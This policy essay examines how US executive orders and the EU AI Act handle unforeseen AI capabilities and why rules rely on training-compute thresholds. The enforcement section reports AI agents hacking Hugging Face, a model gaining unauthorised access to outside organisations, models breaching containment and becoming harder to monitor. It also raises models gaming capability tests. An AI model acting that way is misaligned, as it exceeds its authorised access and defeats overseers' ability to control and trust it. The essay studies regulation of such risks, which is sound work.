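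NTIA officials considered only marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models, earlier open models and other technology such as search engines. They concluded that it is "difficult to extrapolate" the capabilities of open models from current evidence, and that even with perfect forecasts of a model's performance, its marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to measure. For example, a forecaster might know that a model will be able to explain how to culture a pathogen without knowing how many people that would help, since they would also need equipment, materials and practical skill.

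In its chapter *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, NTIA described some risks as "speculative or unforeseen" and attributed many of the surprises to how people use technology, because technical tests can't anticipate everything that users will do with a model. It gave the example of the World Wide Web, whose early promoters expected it to bring people together and didn't foresee that it could also make them lonely. This resembles the point made at Bletchley about users connecting models to other systems.

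At Bletchley, participants had used unpredictability to argue for special caution about open release, because nobody can undo a release, whereas NTIA used it to argue against restrictions for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and argued that an immediate ban would cut off much of the research that could provide that evidence. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

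NTIA acknowledged a problem with this position, since evidence that a model is dangerous may appear only after its release, when a restriction can no longer recall it. Its solution was to use closed models as "leading indicators". Open models tend to gain similar abilities months or years after the best closed ones, so testing closed models gives the government some warning. NTIA called the length of this delay the "policymaking runway". This method relies on observation instead of forecasting, which is sensible if forecasts are poor.

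It works only for abilities that appear first in closed models and that testers notice there. Anyone can fine-tune an open model on specialised data and produce an ability that no closed model has. NTIA was concerned about future models trained on confidential or carefully selected data relevant to weapons.

An appendix describes how the government could prepare without predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear. Officials would track how much expertise a person needs to make a particular weapon with a model's help and how easily they could obtain the materials, with possible responses for each combination. For example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from an unregulated supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Like the thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul, this approach works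 only for dangers that someone has foreseen.

NTIA's advice depends only partly on the claim that capabilities are hard to extrapolate. Without that claim, NTIA's decision not to recommend restrictions would still follow, because its officials thought that good forecasts wouldn't settle the balance of risks and benefits. But the leading indicators would lose much of their purpose, since a government with reliable forecasts would have less need to watch closed models for warnings. The claim therefore matters more to NTIA's advice, which was not binding, than to Biden's order.

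NTIA also showed that setting a numerical limit can involve making a prediction. By defining dual-use foundation models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, Biden had assumed that dangerous models would be large. NTIA pointed out that Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released after the order, had 8 billion parameters and beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. Some tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions. NTIA recommended considering ten factors, including "emergence", which it defined as a model's ability to do tasks that developers hadn't explicitly trained it for. This definition is much broader than the sudden jumps that Wei and colleagues described, and would cover most of what a language model can do after pre-training, when its only explicit task has been to predict the next token.

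### Rescission without a reply

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 executive actions, and the AI order is 59th on the list. The reasons he gave in it concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

Trump gave a reason three days later in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), where he described certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He made it national policy to enhance the country's "global AI dominance". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

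In revoking the order, Trump disagreed with Biden about the cost of regulation. He didn't argue that capabilities are predictable or that large models are safe, so the revocation isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI capabilities are unpredictable. He didn't need to address that claim, because Biden had never made it the reason for the reporting duty. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and a later president could use it to demand similar reports.

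### A test for hacking ability

Trump returned to frontier models on 2 June 2026 with a much shorter order on AI and cybersecurity. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), he wrote that advanced capabilities strengthen the country but also raise "new national security considerations". He gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

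Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Both steps are voluntary, and Trump stated that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

A model's measured ability has thus replaced the size of its training run as the trigger. Biden's threshold applied to models whose abilities nobody knew yet, while Trump's requires officials to determine those abilities first. Testing a finished or nearly finished model doesn't depend on forecasts, so this approach suits capabilities that are hard to foresee. But a careful government would still test models if their capabilities were easy to foresee. Trump's order therefore shows that officials thought they knew which ability to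 worry about, but not that they had changed their minds about prediction.

The tests cover hacking, so the framework could miss unforeseen capabilities in other areas. A model that is unexpectedly good at designing toxins, for example, could score low and fall outside the framework. Developers also no longer have to tell the government about planned training, and they decide whether and when to submit a model.

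The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies some of these gaps, warning that the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security, similar to Britain's when it renamed its institute. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government was willing to compel a developer to act once a model had shown a dangerous ability, even though it made no general rule for models that might have one.

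Outsiders can't judge how well the new framework would handle unforeseen capabilities. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework met its 1 August deadline but that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents. In late September the administration announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). In the title, Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, although Trump's order says it doesn't authorise one.

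## What part did the claim play in the EU rules on models with systemic risk?

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires a company that trains a large enough model for the EU market to notify the authorities and test the model for serious risks. The company can face fines if it doesn't, whereas under Trump's framework developers choose whether to show a new model to the government. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments, which adopted the Act, made one claim in a recital about capabilities that people discover late. None of the articles on general-purpose models repeats it.

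### From a model's capabilities to a company's duties

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the models they run on. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, any company that puts such a model on the EU market has three basic duties: to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that depends on two definitions.

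High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition names no particular ability, so the legislators didn't have to predict which abilities would matter. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities. It may come from a model's reach in the EU market or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

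*Article 51*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations in total to train it, including those used for pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data.

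The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3·10^25 operations. It has to reserve the computing power in advance, so, as *Recital 112* notes, it can know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It may argue that the model is an exception, for instance because it lacks high-impact capabilities. But according to the European Commission's answers on the rules, the company is exempt from the duties only once officials have accepted the argument. If they reject it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

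Article 55 lists the added duties. A company must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The second route, designation, does not depend on a fixed number. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

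These provisions demand very different amounts of knowledge about a model.

| Provision | Who applies it | What they need to know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 operations | The company | How much compute the training will use |
| Argument for an exception | The company, then the Commission | How the model compares with the most advanced ones |
| Evaluation and mitigation | The company | Which risks to look for |
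| Incident reporting | The company | That something has gone wrong |
| Designation | The Commission | What the model can do, or how widely people use it |

Only the presumption can work before the model exists.

### The sentence in Recital 111

The claim appears in *Recital 111*, directly after the definition of high-impact capabilities. The legislators wrote that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market", or when deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, interact with it. This fits one of the four meanings of "unforeseen", that people find an ability only after testing or release. The legislators didn't claim that abilities appear suddenly with scale, that forecasts made before training fail, or that progress outruns expert opinion.

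The recital's wording is modest. "Better understood" implies that developers understand something before release, and "full range" limits the gap in their understanding to part of what a model can do. OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's programming scores therefore does not contradict the claim. The legislators gave no evidence, which is normal for a recital, but the gains in finished models reported by Kojima and by Davidson and colleagues support the claim well.

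The legislators then called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and concluded that the law should "therefore" set a threshold. They didn't explain how the sentence about late discovery supports that conclusion. The most plausible connection is that officials who waited until a model's abilities were fully known would classify it only after people had been using it for a while, so they need something they can measure sooner. They can measure compute early, although *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as an imperfect proxy for risk.

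The sentence is a better reason for re-examining a model after release than for classifying it early. The legislators allowed for later changes, since the Commission can designate a model at any time and can reconsider a designation if the company gives reasons. But they presented the sentence as part of the case for an early threshold and did not say that it also supports these later steps.

A few lines later, the legislators wrote that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. That seems to conflict with the idea that people understand a model fully only after release. The two are compatible if the predictors are meant to capture a model's general level, which tends to rise with scale, and what people discover after release is particular skills. Ganguli and colleagues had drawn this distinction in 2022, but the legislators didn't,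 so a reader who knows only the recital could reasonably wonder which of the two they believed.

### How a law can require foresight and doubt it

In the preceding recital, *Recital 110*, the legislators described systemic risks as including "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, democratic processes and critical sectors. Article 3 also uses the words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" in its definition of systemic risk. So the law covers effects that a company can foresee, although the legislators thought that nobody fully understands a model's capabilities before release.

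A capability is different from its effects. A developer may not know whether its next model will be able to find unknown flaws in banking software, but it can still foresee what would probably follow if the model could, because criminals already exploit such flaws. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a legal standard, based on what a careful company would have expected. A company can meet it by anticipating the kind of harm without knowing the exact ability or the date.

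What a company can foresee also changes over time. Before release, a company might have no reason to expect its model to be good at designing toxins. If a university laboratory then publishes a prompt that brings out this ability, the harm becomes foreseeable, and the company can no longer say that it couldn't have known. The legislators wrote that systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", so the duty to assess them continues after release.

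A gap remains for effects that no careful company would have expected. These count as systemic risks only once they are "actual", which may mean the harm has already happened. The words "include, but are not limited to" in Recital 110 make the gap smaller, although a court would have to decide by how much. The narrower wording does help companies, which can't reasonably take precautions against something nobody has thought of.

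The legislators took much of this recital's list of dangers from texts that governments had agreed a few months earlier, and attributed it to "international approaches". One phrase, on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", comes almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the rest follows the G7 code, including the dangers of models that copy themselves and of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The legislators left out the next sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, about capabilities being hard to predict.

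### How the reason changed between 2021 and 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, as most of the Act still does. A program that assesses creditworthiness, for example, is high-risk because of what a bank does with it. This approach works badly for a model with no single purpose, because nobody can say in advance which use matters. Britain's industry regulators were a poor fit for such models for the same reason.

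Parliament added rules for the models themselves. It adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. In *Key amendments by the EU Parliament to the EU AI Act*, the lawyers Tanna, Dunning and Rayner list the new requirements for "foundation models" among the most significant changes. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the committee draft's definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

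Parliament put the duties in a new Article 28b. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), it didn't treat foundation models as high-risk by default, so a model didn't face the Act's most demanding rules just for being a foundation model. A recital quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* gives one reason for regulating these models: developers can reuse each one in "countless downstream" systems. A flaw in one model can therefore spread to thousands of products. This reason concerns how widely a model is used, and it would apply even to a small model whose abilities were all known.

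Parliament's duties covered foundation models of any size. In December 2023 the negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on two tiers instead, with light duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The heavier duties needed a separate justification, since small models also end up in many products. The legislators based them mainly on "particularly high capabilities", with reach as an alternative. Because the rule depended on how capable a model is, they had to address how well anyone can know that, and they did so in the sentence in Recital 111.

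The Bletchley summit took place between Parliament's vote and the December agreement. The borrowed phrase in Recital 110 shows that the drafters had read the Declaration, which described capabilities as "not fully understood". But the Declaration may not have prompted the sentence on late discovery, which is more precise and worded differently.

### The Commission's explanation of the threshold

The Commission stated the argument from ignorance much more plainly in official questions and answers issued in December 2023, within days of the agreement. The Flemish business agency VLAIO reprinted them as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One of the questions is why 10^25 operations is an appropriate threshold.

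The Commission first answered that the threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It then wrote that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". It said these models could pose systemic risks, so it was "reasonable" to place extra obligations on their providers.

The first answer explains the number, and the second explains the duties. Officials had apparently set the threshold just below models they already knew about. Poor understanding can't explain why it is at 10^25, because researchers don't fully understand smaller models either. The difference, as the Commission wrote elsewhere in the same answers, is that models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful. Poor understanding of a weak model matters less because the model has fewer capabilities that could go unnoticed.

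The Commission didn't specify which kind of ignorance it meant. Its sentence concerns models that already existed, and people had been using GPT-4 since March, so it can't be about forecasts made before training. It is closest to the idea in Recital 111 that people learn what a model can do by using it. But "not yet well enough understood" could also refer to how the model works internally, or to how its known abilities would affect society. The word "yet" suggests that officials expected understanding to improve.

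This is the most direct use of the claim to justify binding duties in the British, American or European documents. The Commission's reasoning is precautionary. It holds the companies responsible for finding out what their models can do, because they built the models and the harm could be large. Many people would accept this argument for a duty to test, since testing produces the missing knowledge, but it would be a much weaker argument for a ban.

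By the spring of 2025 the Commission was explaining the category differently. In its answers on general-purpose models, it wrote that the most advanced models could bring new kinds of risk because they go beyond what earlier ones could do. This argument is based on the lack of experience with such models and doesn't depend on whether their developers could have predicted what they can do. A company might predict exactly how well its model writes persuasive messages and still have no record of what happens when millions of people can use that skill.

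### Turning uncertainty into tasks

The legislators left much of the detail to later texts, including the guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025 on which models and companies the rules cover. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the main test is that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An annex to the guidelines (European Commission, 2025) covers how to estimate training compute from either the hardware used or the model's architecture. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

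The guidelines' rule on modifying finished models is the part least suited to capabilities discovered late. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3·10^24. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, which here would be less than 10^23 operations. A company could therefore give the model a new and dangerous ability with less than a thirtieth of the compute that would make it a provider.

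The Commission wants to spare the many small firms that adapt existing models, which is a good reason. But the original developer is then the only company with duties under these rules for a model that other people keep changing. That makes it more important for the developer to monitor what happens to the model after release.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, addresses this problem. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants. Companies don't have to sign the code. Following it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't follow it has to show that its own methods are adequate. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

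Two of the chapter's measures respond directly to the possibility that a model has abilities nobody has noticed. In Measure 3.2, signatories commit to including open-ended testing in their evaluations, to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties as well as dangers already listed. In Measure 3.5, they commit to monitoring the model after it goes on the market. The chapter also deals with abilities that depend on what surrounds a model. The European Commission notes in its answers about AI agents that several of the chapter's measures cover a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

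Open-ended testing comes closer than anything in the British or American documents to an obligation to search for unforeseen capabilities. Officials may find it hard to enforce. When a company has to test whether its model will help with nerve agents, an inspector can check the questions, the answers and the conclusion. An inspector reviewing a search for anything unexpected can check how many people looked, for how long and with what tools, but can't say when the search is complete. Most enforcement will therefore concern effort and organisation. The Code's Commitment 8 fits this approach by requiring companies to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the allocation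 into a checklist.

The scientific panel is made up of experts who don't work for the developers. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The experts don't need proof, but they must be able to say what the risk is, so a general feeling that a model may have unexpected capabilities wouldn't qualify. The panel is the most obvious way for a discovery by outside researchers to lead to a designation. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply.

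### Striking the claim from the EU rules

Applying the removal test to the EU rules means deleting Recital 111's sentence on late discovery and the Commission's statement that the capabilities of the largest models are "not yet well enough understood".

Without the claim that AI capabilities can be unforeseen, most of the classification would still be justified. The legislators would still have written that systemic risks result from very high capabilities, that compute roughly indicates those capabilities, and that companies know their compute early enough to warn the authorities. The burden of proof would be harder to justify. Recital 112 allows a company to escape classification only "exceptionally". If a developer could establish before release everything its model was able to do, a full set of poor test results would prove its case, and there would be little reason to make exceptions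 rare. Since abilities can turn up later, poor results before release prove less, and it is fairer to let the doubt count against the company.

The duties in Article 55 would also make sense without the claim. A company would still have reason to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, because Recital 110 lists that danger, and to protect the model, because thieves would want it. Reporting serious incidents makes sense for any technology, even one as well understood as aviation. Open-ended testing, which is in the Code but not in the Act, depends most on the claim, because without the claim a company could test only for the listed dangers. Monitoring after release depends partly on the claim, but the legislators gave a separate reason for it in Recital 110. They wrote that risk also depends on how a company distributes a model, which tools the model can use and how easily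 people can remove its safeguards. All of these can change after release even if the model itself doesn't.

The Commission's power to designate models depends only partly on the claim. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, for instance because a very large number of businesses rely on it, and this has nothing to do with unforeseen abilities. It can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Part of that power would be justified even without the claim, since compute is only an approximation of capability and some models below the threshold will be as capable as those above it from the first day. But in its answers on general-purpose models, the Commission also mentions "scaffolding", which anyone can add to a model later, as a way for a smaller model to become a systemic risk. If developers knew everything that a model could do with any scaffold, the Commission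 could decide at release and never return to the question. Its power to designate a model that has been on sale for a year, because somebody has found a way to get more out of it, depends on the claim more than anything else in the Act does.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, and it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger technical staff but no power to compel anyone.

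The first test of these powers came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. New reporting channels may help. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The people who use these channels are among those most likely to notice an ability that the developer missed.

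The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, writes that companies with systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told companies to get their advanced models under control and added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

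By mid-October the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent the companies requests about two incidents. One was the Hugging Face attack, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both note that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

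The Act can be read either way on whether its rules apply before a model is released. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may leave out an agent that escapes during a test of an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risks that stem from the development of a model with systemic risk, and the European Commission has read some of the duties as applying before release. The question matters for unforeseen capabilities because many of them first appear in a developer's own tests. If the exclusion applies, the law will cover a dangerous capability discovered in testing only when the model is about to be released.

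The panel contributed questions to these requests after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission reports that officials asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. With these questions, officials treated a surprise as evidence about a company's methods and asked whether the company had learned from it.

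By late November the Commission had publicly described requests for information, but no fines or withdrawals. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three campaign and research groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Compute is fairly easy to check because a training run leaves records of the machines and hours it used. Test results are harder to check. Inspectors can repeat a company's tests to confirm that it reported them honestly, but a company can honestly report finding nothing when its tests missed an ability the model has.

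## If capabilities cannot be foreseen, why did the rules turn on training compute?

Biden's order and the EU's AI Act both sorted models by the number of operations used to train them, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 respectively. This makes sense only if training compute indicates something about how dangerous a model is. Yet the United States and the EU agreed at Bletchley that frontier capabilities are "hard to predict". If officials can't tell what a model will be able to do, it is fair to ask how they can know that models become worrying at a particular amount of compute.

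A regulator can expect a larger model to be more capable overall without knowing which abilities it will add, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Life insurers similarly charge older customers more without knowing who will die or of what. But regulators in 2023 had only a handful of large models to judge from, far less evidence than insurers' centuries of records.

### A cheap first filter

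Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, while calling compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is imperfect. If each correlation were 0.8, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5 in the simplest case (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The last link is especially weak, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society copes with attacks.

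Their case for using training compute anyway is mostly about timing and cost. A company can estimate compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the design or the data. A company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, provided its methods stay the same. It could cheat on a capability test much more easily, by making a model score badly without making it less able. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a single final run at about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25, at 2024 rental prices, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

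Capability tests indicate danger more directly than training compute does, but testers need a finished or partly trained model, and they struggle to prove that it lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter", test the models that exceed the threshold, and let the results decide which safeguards a company needs. In general, they think a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, and heavier duties should wait for a better measure. Other regulators work this way, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment.

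On this view, the difficulty of predicting specific skills is a reason to use a broad trigger. In 2024, Heim and Koessler sorted models into bands of training compute relative to the most advanced models of the day. They placed models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 operations above the frontier and considered these the most important to cover, because they "may have unprecedented and hard-to-predict dangerous capabilities". Models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations were at the frontier, where a government might want to verify companies' claims about them. The American threshold covered only the higher band, and the European one covered both. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same bands and associates the highest with novel capabilities that are difficult to predict.

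The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways for governments to pause AI development, rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they can't account for every potential risk. That is true. A count of operations doesn't identify any risks, but it can serve as a trigger even when nobody has thought of the risk.

### Why the same ignorance counts against a fixed number

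Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had reviewed the UK discussion paper, drew the opposite conclusion from the same inability to foresee capabilities. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that relying on thresholds "overestimates our ability to predict what abilities emerge at different scales". Governments that draw a line at 10^26 imply that something changes around there, but none had explained what. The evidence on scaling was thin because each data point is a trained model, and researchers often have fewer than 100. Policymakers need forecasts that extend several orders of magnitude beyond that data. Hooker noted that one skill, writing computer code, is fairly predictable and has improved steadily across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

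Hooker also complained that no policy had justified its threshold. The European Commission's reason for choosing 10^25 was that it captured the most advanced models of 2023, which doesn't show that danger begins there. Heim and Koessler offer an answer. They treat the threshold as the limit of people's experience with models, so a regulator can set it knowing only how much compute the largest existing models used. Their answer assumes that new abilities come mainly from more compute.

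Hooker thought this connection was already weakening. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credited better data, better training methods and techniques that improve models after training with little extra compute. These comparisons are between newer and older models, and they use parameter counts, which are only loosely related to compute. They are good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but weaker evidence that compute matters little among models built at the same time with the same methods.

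The two papers also disagree about post-training enhancements. Both accept estimates that these can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker pointed out that a threshold on training compute does not count them, even when a user gives a model whole books of specialised material to work from. Heim and Koessler doubted that enhancements would let a small model overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of them work better on large models. They suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about tenfold for future improvements, which would not cover gains at the upper end of the estimates.

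Distillation is another way around the threshold. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a company that trains a large "teacher" model, then uses it to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but needs fewer than 10^25 training operations. The firm adds that this might not work under the AI Act, because the Act also allows models to be classified by benchmarks and other indicators.

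Biden's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, shows how hard it is to choose a number. By mid-2024 a model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it by a factor of six, and Hooker saw no sign that it was clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also face the general threshold of 10^26 instead by keeping biological data just under half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biological threshold made sense. Researchers knew little about how such models scale, and specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more developers would have to report.

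Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. Each year officials would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures, so nobody would have to predict where danger starts. But a company couldn't know before training whether its model would be in that group, since that depends on what its rivals build, and some scores in the index would exist only after training. The proposal would help officials decide which models to examine but give them less warning.

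Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that governments should combine compute with other measures and update the compute threshold. They disagree mainly about how fast the relationship between compute and capability is changing. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual, while Hooker thought it was happening too quickly for any fixed threshold.

### How long a run takes

A cluster at the American reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would take about 11.6 days to finish a training run of 10^26 operations and about 28 hours to finish one of 10^25. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. At a third of full speed, the longer run would take about five weeks and the shorter one three and a half days.

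Either way, the shorter run would finish well within the two weeks the AI Act allows for notifying the Commission. A count kept during training would therefore give officials very little warning, so the warning has to come from the company's plans. A rule about big clusters would not catch every big model either, because a cluster a hundredth of that size, which the American order didn't require anyone to report, could reach 10^25 operations in just under four months at full speed.

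According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the American and European thresholds.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Many supporters of thresholds assumed that the most capable models would be those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that this had consistently been true of frontier language models, so dangerous new abilities would probably appear first in the largest ones.

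Anthropic published evidence against part of this assumption on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figures include post-training. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expected that AI systems doing more of the research on algorithms could speed up progress even if training runs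 didn't grow much.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, the threshold missed the kind of case that supporters of a broad trigger had in mind, in which a model does something dangerous that its developer hadn't prepared for.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, noted that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. The most capable Claude models may therefore still be the ones trained with the most compute. The disclosure shows that a model can advance the frontier with less compute than the American threshold, but not that compute has stopped mattering. McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation of AI research.

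Heim and Koessler had warned that better algorithms would be a reason to lower the American compute threshold, but Trump revoked the order before anyone lowered it. A government that chooses such a threshold therefore has to estimate how capable a model trained with that much compute will be in a few years, even if it never tries to predict a specific skill.

The disclosure also makes compute less useful for verification. Supporters of international AI agreements often propose that inspectors monitor large clusters, and backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for such plans, since a country or company could train a strong model on unmonitored hardware.

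### Loss as an alternative

Loss is a more direct indicator of ability than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure. Companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss even if compute stays the same, so loss captures much of what a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who calls the measure "directionally much better than just compute".

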